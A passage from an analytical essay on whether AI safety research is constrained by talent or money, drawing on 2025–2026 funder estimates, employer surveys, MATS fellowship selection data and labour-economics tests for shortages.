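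Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, and that the selection he describes would work the same way if they were. The headcounts can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect many people on tractable empirical agendas and very few on the learning-theoretic agenda. Wentworth declines to argue in this essay that the popular work misses the important problems, and instead links to other posts that make the case.

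His proposed remedy, recruiting different people, also suggests that the opportunity cost is smaller than it first appears. He thinks that making progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, that most people now entering the field don't have it, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. If so, moving the 480 people would achieve less than recruiting others, because most of the 480 would be unproductive on the agendas he favours. His evidence that suitable recruits exist is that physicists he has met, including people at a theory conference called ILLIAD, tend to see ways to approach the hard problems quickly. He doesn't report how many of them went on to solve anything.

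### How much money there is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each large funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs an open grants platform. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
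| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

If the forecasts hold, giving will have more than tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In May, lukeprog wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, alone.

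The totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds a smaller organisation that then makes grants. Manifund doesn't think this affects the overall picture. The forecasts can change a lot. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million, after doubling the increase from the first half of the year. By November the estimate had fallen to $200 million.

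It is also unclear how much of the money has been granted. By November, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds that Manifund tracks. Manifund knows of three large grants missing from the database, worth about $240 million in total. The publicly known grants therefore add up to little more than half of the expected billion. There may also be unannounced grants.

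Far more money may be on the way. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, and a twentieth of that $37 billion would match the table's total for 2026.

But the $37 billion is for all causes. The assets also depend heavily on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the donors may not give at that rate. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for this money. Coefficient Giving already supports global health and animal welfare on a large scale, so a good part of any new money might go to those causes.

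### Dollars per person

Dividing the money by the headcount gives the following:

| Assumption | Money | FTEs | Dollars per FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, McAleese's count | $566 million | 1,100 | $510,000 |
| 2025, without company and government staff | $566 million | 826 | $690,000 |
| 2026, Abramovitch's extrapolation | $1.85 billion | 1,400 | $1.3 million |
| 2026, if the true number is twice as high | $1.85 billion | 2,800 | $660,000 |
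| 2026, without company and government staff | $1.85 billion | 1,050 | $1.8 million |

The rows without company and government staff exclude people at AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because philanthropists mostly don't pay their salaries. The 2026 figures in these rows are calculated as if those employers' share of the field has not changed. If McAleese's errors are mainly about company staff, as his critics suspect, these rows are more reliable.

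Even the lowest 2026 figure is more than three times $190,000, the top salary in FAR.AI's advertisement. Offices, benefits and support staff add to the cost of a researcher but would not usually triple it. On the face of it, funders plan to spend much more than it would take to pay everyone now in the field, so another million dollars should be easier to find than another researcher. In the planner's terms, headcount would have a high shadow price and money a low one.

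That is some evidence that the field is talent-constrained, but there are several other ways to get a high ratio.

The money an organisation needs per person depends partly on how much computing its work requires. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year to employ and can put $1 million of computing to good use, fully funding the work costs $1.3 million per person, and an organisation with $800,000 per person would be short of money. Coefficient Giving has awarded Redwood Research, which works on control, more than $70 million over two years. McAleese put Redwood's staff at 10 FTEs in 2025. If it had stayed that size, the grant would come to more than $3.5 million per person per year, so it must be meant to pay for many new staff, a lot of computing, or both.

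Much of the money also goes to things other than alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on what it calls AI resilience includes defence against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and fieldbuilding covers events, shared offices and training. The headcount probably leaves out many trainees, because McAleese gives MATS 20 FTEs, which looks more like its staff than its fellows. If 2,000 to 2,500 people complete fellowships in 2026, as the *Talent Constraints* overview predicts, and each does three months of full-time work, that would add 500 to 625 FTEs.

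Dollars per person also depend on timing. Funders can announce a multi-year grant all at once, while the recipient spends it gradually. According to lukeprog, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year. This shortage of grantmakers could occur even if plenty of good researchers were waiting for posts. Hiring researchers takes time as well. When funding triples in a year and headcount grows by 20% or 30%, dollars per person will jump whether or not there are enough suitable candidates.

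The ratio is also an average over the whole field, whereas the definition of talent-constrained concerns the next hire at the going pay. The average could be very high while a particular agenda has almost no money. Arb Research doesn't compile funding figures, so the calculation can't be repeated for each row of its table. Manifund describes one small case, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which received more than 100 applications in its first round in 2026 and gave eight of them a total of $132,000, or about $16,500 each. Manifund doesn't report how many of the others were good, but if even ten were, that agenda was short of money in the same year that the field as a whole had over $1 million per person.

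## Surveys and interviews: what employers and funders say they lack

Since 2017, several groups have asked employers and funders what they lack. Their answers should help indicate whether an organisation with money to spend can find another suitable researcher, which funding per researcher can't show.

### The price of a recent hire

The early surveys covered effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Some of its organisations work on AI risk, others on global poverty or animal welfare. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people by questionnaire, most of them at a meeting of the movement's leaders. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 people by questionnaire the following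 summer.

Both times, respondents imagined losing a typical recent hire for three years, during which nobody else could employ that person either. They then named the amount of money that would exactly make up for the loss.

| Hire and year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $1.0 million | $7.6 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $3.0 million | $7.4 million |
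| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $250,000 | $1.2 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $450,000 | $1.05 million |

The medians are a better guide than the means, which a few very large answers pull up. Leaving out a single answer from 2017 cuts that year's mean for a senior hire to $3.6 million. In 2018, nine of the 27 respondents wanted $10 million or more for a senior hire, while a tenth would have accepted $380,000 or less.

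An employer's answer is roughly λ/μ, the ratio of the planner's two shadow prices, because the employer would lose what the person adds, save their salary, and want enough money to make up the difference. Weak bets use up more value in researcher time than in money only if λ/μ exceeds the salary w. Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) puts a typical salary at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that took part, at under $100,000. If the answers are right, λ/μ is somewhat above salary for junior hires and about ten times salary for senior ones.

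But λ/μ can be high because people are scarce or because the organisation has little use for more money. Suppose an employer that lost someone would produce three fewer results over the three years, after allowing for the salary it saved. If another $1 million would add one result, the employer should ask for $3 million to make up for the loss. If donors already give it nearly everything it can use, and another $1 million would add only a tenth of a result, it should ask for $30 million for the same person. Respondents could have imagined giving the spare money to an organisation that needed it more, but 80,000 Hours doubted that they all did.

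In 2017, 18 people estimated how much more good their organisation would do with twice the funding or twice the pool of applicants. On average they said 36% more with the funding and 48% more with the applicants, which still favours people, but by a much smaller margin than in the dollar figures.

### Why the answers drew criticism

Readers soon noticed that organisations claiming to value a hire at millions of dollars were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) tried to explain this. The survey question was about someone the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust, while a new hire would take up senior staff time at each of those stages and might still not work out.

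80,000 Hours later illustrated the point with invented figures. In its example, managing any new person uses $100,000 of a manager's time a year, and three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value. After subtracting the manager's time, the candidates are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer. An organisation can therefore value its most recent hire highly and still gain nothing by hiring the third-best applicant.

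One commenter replied that "talent-constrained" was then the wrong label, because these organisations couldn't use the talent that was applying to them, and nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it couldn't use more funding. The commenter thought the real limit was their capacity to take people on. Another commenter argued that every extra cost of hiring was a reason to value a new recruit less, so the published figures were too high for anyone deciding whether to take a job. The 80,000 Hours employee who had written the question conceded that the framing "was probably a mistake".

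In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a note to both survey pages, saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that naming specific skills was more useful. The following month it said that the estimates were quite likely to be wrong. Most respondents seem to have spent a couple of minutes on them. Respondents may have overvalued hires, because people can easily picture losing a colleague but find it harder to picture how they would adjust, or everything they could do with a few hundred thousand dollars. They may also have forgotten that the loss would free up a manager. On the other hand, they may have undervalued junior hires by ignoring the chance that one grows into a manager who can take on others. Even so, 80,000 Hours took the surveys as evidence that leaders thought their recent hires were plausibly worth more than a six-figure donation every year.

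The 2017 questionnaire included a question about why these employers didn't simply offer more pay. One respondent guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%, and added that existing staff would probably need the raise too. If total staff grew by the same proportion, the supply elasticity would be 0.2, and adding one more person would cost six salaries, though this rests on one manager's guess about one employer. Another respondent didn't know of any way money could help, because qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought that enough people could eventually do the work, and that the problem was learning to trust and train them.

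The surveys also contain little information about alignment researchers. Typical senior hires were chief executives and directors of operations or research, and typical junior hires included research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers. In the 2018 survey, only four of the 37 respondents worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

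80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 18 answers had a median of $2.5 million and a mean of $3.3 million. But they depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, and some may have had in mind grants that year and others grants decades later.

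### Later surveys

In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises the leaders' meeting, ran the next survey with 80,000 Hours. They sent it to 56 people, and 33 replied. They dropped the question about money and asked respondents to rate their organisation's funding and talent constraints from 1 to 5. A talent rating of 1 meant that the organisation could hire many outstanding candidates but lacked the capacity to absorb them. The ratings had barely changed since 2018. When respondents wrote about other constraints, they mentioned management and the ability to bring in newcomers far more often than anything else. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision and more guidance on research priorities.

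The sample was narrow. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, a reader worked out that about half the respondents were in London and complained that organisations working on global poverty were missing. The organisers replied that they had invited people who shape the movement's direction. These people may be well informed about AI safety, but most don't recruit alignment researchers.

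Five years later, 25 people took part in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which split the old question into parts:

| What the employer would need compensation for | Junior hire, mean | Senior hire, mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting its second choice instead of its first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |

These figures are far lower than the means from 2017 and 2018. Rethink Priorities explains that the earlier question was about an existing employee who could not work for anyone for three years, and that it did not account for a replacement. The new answers varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents said the questions were too difficult.

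The value of leaving a weak agenda depends partly on whether someone else would have filled the researcher's new job. If the runner-up would have taken it, the new employer gains the difference between its first and second choices. If the job would have stayed empty, the employer gains about three times as much on these averages. In the first case, the field also gains something if the displaced runner-up finds useful work elsewhere.

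### The MATS interviews

MATS Research asked AI safety employers directly. It published its first round in May 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, and sorted the people that employers wanted into three types:

- Connectors create new research agendas.
- Iterators run experiments and develop ideas quickly within an established agenda.
- Amplifiers help others do more, by managing research, coordinating projects between organisations or turning technical work into policy.

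John Teichman, who conducted the next round, said Connectors were less in demand at that time. A typical organisation had one Connector, who founded it to pursue a new agenda, and everyone else was an Iterator. If so, a weak agenda occupies one or two Connectors and a larger number of Iterators, and the resulting loss depends on which type other employers are short of.

Teichman's 23 interviews in late 2025 covered companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors, so organisations choose people who need very little supervision, can set their own research direction and can contribute immediately.

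Because mentors are scarce, adding a senior researcher can help the field much more than adding a junior one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior researcher working alone produces two results a year. If she spends half her time supervising four juniors, she and each junior produce one result, for a total of five. Juniors produce nothing without a supervisor. While juniors are waiting for places, one more senior researcher therefore adds five results a year and one more junior adds none. In this example, moving a junior away from a weak agenda would also add nothing unless a mentor came too.

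Some larger organisations clearly had room to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. Such an employer may have money, mentors and good applicants and still be unable to hire a researcher who leaves a weak agenda. That researcher may also be unable to get a job putting safety research into production at a big AI company. These companies mostly fill such jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, and the work requires software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire.

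Employers also struggle to recognise the people they want. According to MATS Research, they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on praise from a colleague whose judgement they know. Many find a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Part of the reported shortage may therefore reflect employers' difficulty in identifying good candidates, and better assessment, as well as training, might give the field more senior researchers. One suggestion was a four-week work trial, which would produce less research but let an organisation screen four to five times as many candidates.

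In late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. They also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies already had AI agents building entire features, and found that experienced engineers caught bad designs in the results while junior engineers often accepted them. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance.

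These are forecasts, and nobody seems to have checked the 2024 ones. When a commenter asked, Teichman said he hadn't formally assessed them but thought the three types had held up. He said companies now wanted something between a Connector and an Iterator, or an Iterator with exceptional research taste. That makes good judgement about which problems to work on the scarce skill, and employers would presumably look for it in anyone who had spent years on an agenda they considered weak.

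### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Funders also report a shortage of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

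In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours found that the median leader discounted future donations by 16% a year. At that rate, $30 million granted a year late is worth about $25.9 million granted today, so the delay costs about $4.1 million rather than the full $30 million. That is still many times a grantmaker's salary, but this estimate assumes that the grants are good and that colleagues couldn't have made the same ones. People who expect powerful AI within a few years would use a higher rate.

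Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged the post on two grounds. He had asked another grantmaker, Julian Hazell, why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want these jobs, and understood him to say that they needed people with about six years' experience. If so, Alexander argued, the advertisement should say that, or thousands of people would waste their time applying. He also didn't see why money had to sit idle. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, including MATS and METR, which tests AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in people like him for a month or two to give millions to such groups. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it is hard, the smaller fund is doing harm and should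 stop.

Muehlhauser replied that generalist grantmakers often come straight from university, and that four on his team had moved large sums within 18 months. But his organisation can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Good organisations can still have funding gaps because they want a wider range of donors, their extra projects fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or nobody has had time to look at them again. He expected most of the additional staff time to go into developing strategy and creating new projects. Creating a project means identifying a gap and persuading someone to found an organisation to fill it, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

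Marcus Abramovitch questioned the numbers. He divided his extrapolated 1,400 FTEs by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 each. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker covers about three organisations, and many of their grants are renewals that should need little investigation. Leaving out company and government staff would lower the ratio to about 21. He also guessed that grantmakers are more talented than the average person they fund, so having too many of them would waste talent.

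A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field was the wrong thing to count, because much of a grantmaker's job is to bring in others, and grant renewals often involve advising on strategy and key hires. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if funders have plenty of money and few good things to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

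Manifund's forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026 suggests a different conclusion from Abramovitch's ratio. It comes to $37 million each for 50 people, which fits Muehlhauser's account. There may be few grantmakers relative to the money they handle, but many relative to the organisations they can fund. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought this was roughly the situation, with lots of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers would be useful only if they could create good projects from nothing. Muehlhauser says his team has had strong success with this, but the post doesn't include results that an outsider could check, so Scher's doubt remains reasonable.

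### Which people are scarce

Most of these sources have a stake in the answer. Employers were estimating the value of their own recent hires, Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and MATS trains researchers for the organisations it interviewed. The MATS report thanks Coefficient Giving and two other funders for their support and invites donations. Its finding is partly against its interest, though, because a programme that mostly brings in newcomers gains little by telling donors that the field can't absorb them.

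The sources are also not independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches similar conclusions to MATS, but its author warns that the overview relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. The samples are small, from 18 to 38 people, and several organisations appear in more than one survey.

The answers also mostly describe what people say they would do. Nobody in the surveys had to give up a recent hire for $3 million. Some of their behaviour is consistent with their answers, however. Muehlhauser's organisation leaves posts empty when no candidate meets its standard, which implies that it values an extra junior grantmaker less than the manager's time that person would use. One outside commenter asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up, and another suspected that it cared too much about being an elite employer. An unusually high standard would make good candidates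 look scarcer than they are.

The price put on the last hire also shouldn't be treated as the value of any researcher, because the people in the 2017 and 2018 questions had passed a selection process, finished their training and won their managers' trust. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2018 explanation said that organisations would take nearly everyone able to run a research group or work without much supervision, but couldn't find places for all the talented juniors, and that even a full-time trainer couldn't manage dozens at once. Later evidence has mostly supported this distinction between the two groups.

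These sources describe the scarce person as an experienced researcher who can choose good problems, work alone and supervise others. Research managers may be the scarcest of all, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they don't have to be great researchers themselves. Among funders, the equivalent is a senior grantmaker who can manage junior ones. If one of the funder's three grantees has these skills and the other two need supervision, most of the scarce time used is that grantee's, and the rest is whatever time a mentor spends on the other two.

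## Hiring records: applications, rejections, vacancies and pay

Employers lose nothing by overstating a shortage when interviewed, but their hiring records are harder to exaggerate. Economists have worked out which signs of a shortage to look for in those records.

### How to recognise a shortage

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, defines a labour shortage as vacancies that firms can't fill at the wage they currently pay. In a simple market, employers close the gap by raising pay until enough people come forward. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied American engineers and scientists, for whom demand kept growing. In that case, pay rises each year but stays below the level that would fill every post.

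A version of Arrow's model with one market shows how large such a shortage gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand grows by 100 posts a year, that a $10,000 raise would close a gap of 100 posts, and that employers raise pay by $100 a year for each unfilled post. The market settles at 100 unfilled posts, with pay rising by $10,000 a year. If employers react half as fast, pay still ends up rising by $10,000 a year, but 200 posts stay empty. In general,

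lasting shortage = g / (m × k)

where g is the yearly growth in demand, m is the number of posts that one extra dollar of pay closes, and k is the yearly raise per unfilled post. If pay never responds, k is zero and the number of empty posts keeps growing.

The test for a shortage is therefore whether vacancies persist at the going pay and whether pay rises. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, explain how to apply it when data are poor. They consider a rise in the number and length of vacancies the best evidence, though no clear line separates a shortage from a tight market. Without vacancy data, they look for employers who recruit more widely, lower their requirements, train people, replace labour with machines, or raise pay faster than employers in similar occupations do. Pay is a poor guide where a third party sets it, as often happens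 in health care. The same may be true of non-profits whose salaries depend on what a funder will approve.

### False alarms in American science

The economists Blank and Stigler applied the pay test to American engineers in the 1950s, when many people believed there were too few. Engineers' pay had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, dentists and lawyers, according to *Science, Technology, and Government*, published by the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank.

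A more embarrassing case came in the late 1980s, when leaders of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, warned of a "looming shortfall" of scientists and engineers. The Scientist's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage of Scientists* put the predicted shortfall at almost 400,000 by 2000. Within a few years a surplus was growing instead, and a congressional subcommittee investigated. Michael Teitelbaum, who worked at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, notes that the NSF's own specialists on the scientific workforce had strongly doubted the forecast. Butz, Bloom and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found that in the 1990s unemployment among chemists and new PhDs in mathematics and biomedicine generally rose or held level while overall unemployment fell.

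Eric Weinstein, in *How & Why Government, Universities, & Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages*, blames the failed forecast of a scientist shortage on the method of the official studies, which projected the number of future scientists from population trends and ignored wages. He also argues that officials understood the effect of wages and used the alarm about a shortage to keep scientists' pay down, by letting employers recruit more workers from abroad. His evidence is an unsigned NSF study from 1986 and a conversation with its author. The forecast failed whether or not he is right about the officials' motives.

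When pay does rise, students can respond quickly. Oil companies raised entry-level pay for petroleum engineers in the early 2000s, after decades of little hiring. Freeman and Salzman report in *Engineering in a Global Economy* that by 2012 there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06. Departments worried that the jobs would disappear before the students arrived. Ivanchev (2019), in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?*, reviews a book by Teitelbaum that describes five American cycles since the Second World War, each lasting ten to twenty years. In each cycle, leaders raised an alarm, funding and student numbers surged, and a glut followed.

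Some of the same conditions exist in alignment. Funders hear that talent is scarce and pay for training, and 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish fellowships this year. A field of 1,400 FTEs growing by 25% a year would add 350 posts, and a field twice that size would add 700. That would be enough for 14% to 35% of the fellows, not counting posts that open when people leave.

Some fellows appear in that total more than once, which makes the mismatch smaller. Among more than 600 alumni, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another programme, and fewer who had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp or ARENA. Funding for hiring is also growing quickly, unlike in the American busts. But the training programmes mostly produce junior researchers, and employers told MATS they expected to want fewer of those.

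### Applications to fellowships

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, but its author had not yet published the data behind the figure. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for.

MATS publishes the most detailed records. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers its summer 2026 round:

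| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) points out that cohort size limits offers but not rankings, so 63 is a rough count of the acceptable applicants MATS had no room for. It is probably an undercount, since a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people.

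MATS applicants could each choose several tracks, and 687 chose theory. That is more than nine times the highest estimate of full-time equivalents working on the eight small theoretical agendas that Arb Research counted, although MATS's theory track may cover other work too. A funder who wants more people on those agendas would have plenty of newcomers to choose from.

MATS has become much more selective. Someone from MATS says in an online comment, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). They also say that mentors' ratings of the fellows have consistently risen. But MATS (2026) compared the four cohorts before summer 2026 and found almost no change, with average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may expect more each year, or the extra applicants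 may have included few stronger candidates.

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes an earlier MATS figure of 80% for pre-2025 alumni, and says fellowships as a whole are unlikely to do better. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey was voluntary and skews towards successful people, so placement rates that depend on it are probably too high. If 75% of this year's 2,000 or more fellows found work in the field, it would gain at least 1,500 people, more than the 1,400 FTEs Abramovitch estimated it already had. Other programmes therefore probably place a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS, unless the headcounts are far too low.

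### Job rounds

Nobody seems to publish comparable records of job applications. Hiring managers have described receiving hundreds of applications for one post, 670 in one case, while some posts stay empty for months. One experienced candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some people who run training programmes have the impression that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post, such as programme manager, attracts five or fewer.

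These are anecdotes, and the people who run programmes for non-researchers have a reason to emphasise the second number. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly reports that many non-research jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Its author adds that lacking a head of operations can stop an organisation from growing, so hiring one might allow it to take on several more researchers. Some research posts might therefore be empty because the organisation lacks a good administrator.

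If dozens of qualified people really do apply for a typical research post, the first part of the economists' test fails for researchers in general. It could still hold for senior researchers, which an average over all research posts would not show. Checking this would require records of how long posts stay open at each level of seniority.

### Pay

The second part of the test is harder to apply because there seems to be no published data series on alignment researchers' pay. FAR.AI's salary range of $120,000 to $190,000 comes from one job advertisement.

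MATS's stipends give a partial picture of entry-level pay. In winter 2023–24 MATS cut its stipend by a quarter, from $40 an hour to $30, after feedback from alumni, which suggests it was not struggling to attract newcomers. For autumn 2026 MATS (2026) advertises $7,680 a month for fellows who stay on for a 6 to 12 month extension, or about $44 an hour for a 40-hour week. The difference between $30 and $44 overstates any real rise in entry-level pay, because fellows on the extension have more experience and some of the difference is inflation.

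Comparable figures for non-profits, government institutes and AI companies also seem to be missing. AI companies can pay with commercial money, so they presumably offer more, and most people who work on alignment take a pay cut to do it. How much the gap matters to a funder depends on why researchers accept it. For example, a researcher might earn $160,000 a year at a non-profit when she could earn $400,000 building products at an AI company (both figures are invented). If she accepts the lower salary because she cares about AI safety, she would probably move to a stronger agenda at the same salary. If she accepts it because she loves her particular topic, she has no reason to stay once that agenda closes, and the company is her next-best job. She might also join the company's safety team and get the higher salary without leaving alignment.

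The $400,000 reflects what she would add to the company's business. It shouldn't count toward what the alignment field loses when she works on a weak agenda, since the field wouldn't have received it. But it affects the chance that she moves to a stronger agenda.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done instead of the program, allowing several answers. Of the fellows, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% might have done alignment research with a mentor. In a 2024 survey of alumni, MATS found a few people who had moved to work that advances AI capabilities, including one on a team at Anthropic that trains new models. Commercial AI is a realistic alternative for people at this level, though the fellows were only asked what they might have done that winter.

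Low pay doesn't show that a field is short of people. Teitelbaum cites an estimate that American bioscientists, who train for 10 to 12 years after a first degree, earn about $1 million less over a lifetime than doctors. Many young people entered the biosciences anyway, which he attributes partly to a sense of calling. Many people in alignment feel something similar, so pay there could stay flat during a shortage or low during a surplus.

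Employers in a shortage may also train more people or lower their entry requirements, and the evidence on these responses is mixed. Alignment organisations are training people, and MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 to expand its capacity. They haven't lowered their requirements for newcomers, as far as the MATS figures show. This doesn't rule out a shortage, because Barnow and colleagues found that occupations with persistently tight labour markets, such as pharmacy, had raised their entry requirements. Still, MATS turns away 94% of applicants and has a waiting list, so it isn't short of juniors at the pay it offers. The case for a shortage of senior researchers rests mainly on the MATS interviews, and the test can neither confirm nor refute it until someone collects vacancy and pay data.

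### Why there are so many rejections beside empty posts

Some employers and fellowships reject nearly all applicants and still have unfilled places. They may get too few able applicants, lack mentors for those just below the bar, or be bad at selecting people.

MATS leans towards the explanation that able people are scarce, since it concludes that the quality of a cohort depends more on who applies than on how it scores them. Mentors' ratings of fellows stayed flat as the programme became much more selective, which fits this explanation, because selectivity should have produced better fellows if the pool had contained many strong candidates. The ratings are a weak measure, though, as MATS found that most of the variation in them comes from one overall impression of the fellow.

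The evidence on mentors is less straightforward than the interviews suggest. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. For winter 2026, it planned to accept only 27% of mentor applicants. Plenty of researchers are therefore willing to supervise, and either the number of places or the standard for mentors limits the programme. The summer 2026 cohort had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, or roughly 1.2 fellows per mentor. Good mentors are scarce if MATS is right to reject most would-be mentors, but if it is too strict, the field has unused supervision as well as unused applicants.

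There is also good evidence that selection is noisy. In three cohorts, MATS found that scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the people admitted. All the application measures together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. These comparisons leave out the applicants MATS rejected, so the scores may be more useful for ruling out weak applicants than the figures suggest.

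Selecting applicants by even a fairly informative score misses many good people when places are few. Suppose application scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, and scores explain 25% of the variation in performance across all 2,203 applicants. If MATS admitted the 126 highest scorers, only about 32 of them would be among the 126 who would have performed best. If scores explained 49% of the variation, about 51 would be.

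More careful selection would take up applicants' time as well as reviewers'. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application, including 4 on the general form. If the 804 applicants who reached mentors in summer 2026 had each spent 22 hours, and the rest 4, the round would have taken them about 23,000 hours. That is more than a third of the 60,000 hours that 126 fellows work in a 12-week programme. This estimate relies on one person's log from the previous round, when MATS reviewed applications differently, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

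MATS could test these explanations by reserving 20 places for people drawn at random from the 615 applicants whom mentors reviewed but didn't rank. If they did as well as the fellows MATS chose in the usual way, selection would be the problem. If they did worse, MATS could give some of them another six months with a mentor. If those people caught up, the limit would be mentoring, and if hardly any did, it would be a shortage of able people. Twenty places would reveal only large differences, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

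A cheaper method is to follow the 63 people on the waiting list and compare them with the lowest-ranked fellows who got in. When employers leave a research post empty, they could also record whether they turned down the best candidate because of poor work, a need for more supervision than they could give, or too much uncertainty to take the risk. We would learn more from a few dozen of these records than from another survey.

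### What a weak bet costs for a senior and for a junior

In the earlier example, a senior researcher and the four juniors she supervises together produce five results a year. Suppose that the same group would produce only 30% as much, or 1.5 results, on a weak agenda, and that other juniors are waiting for places on the strong one.

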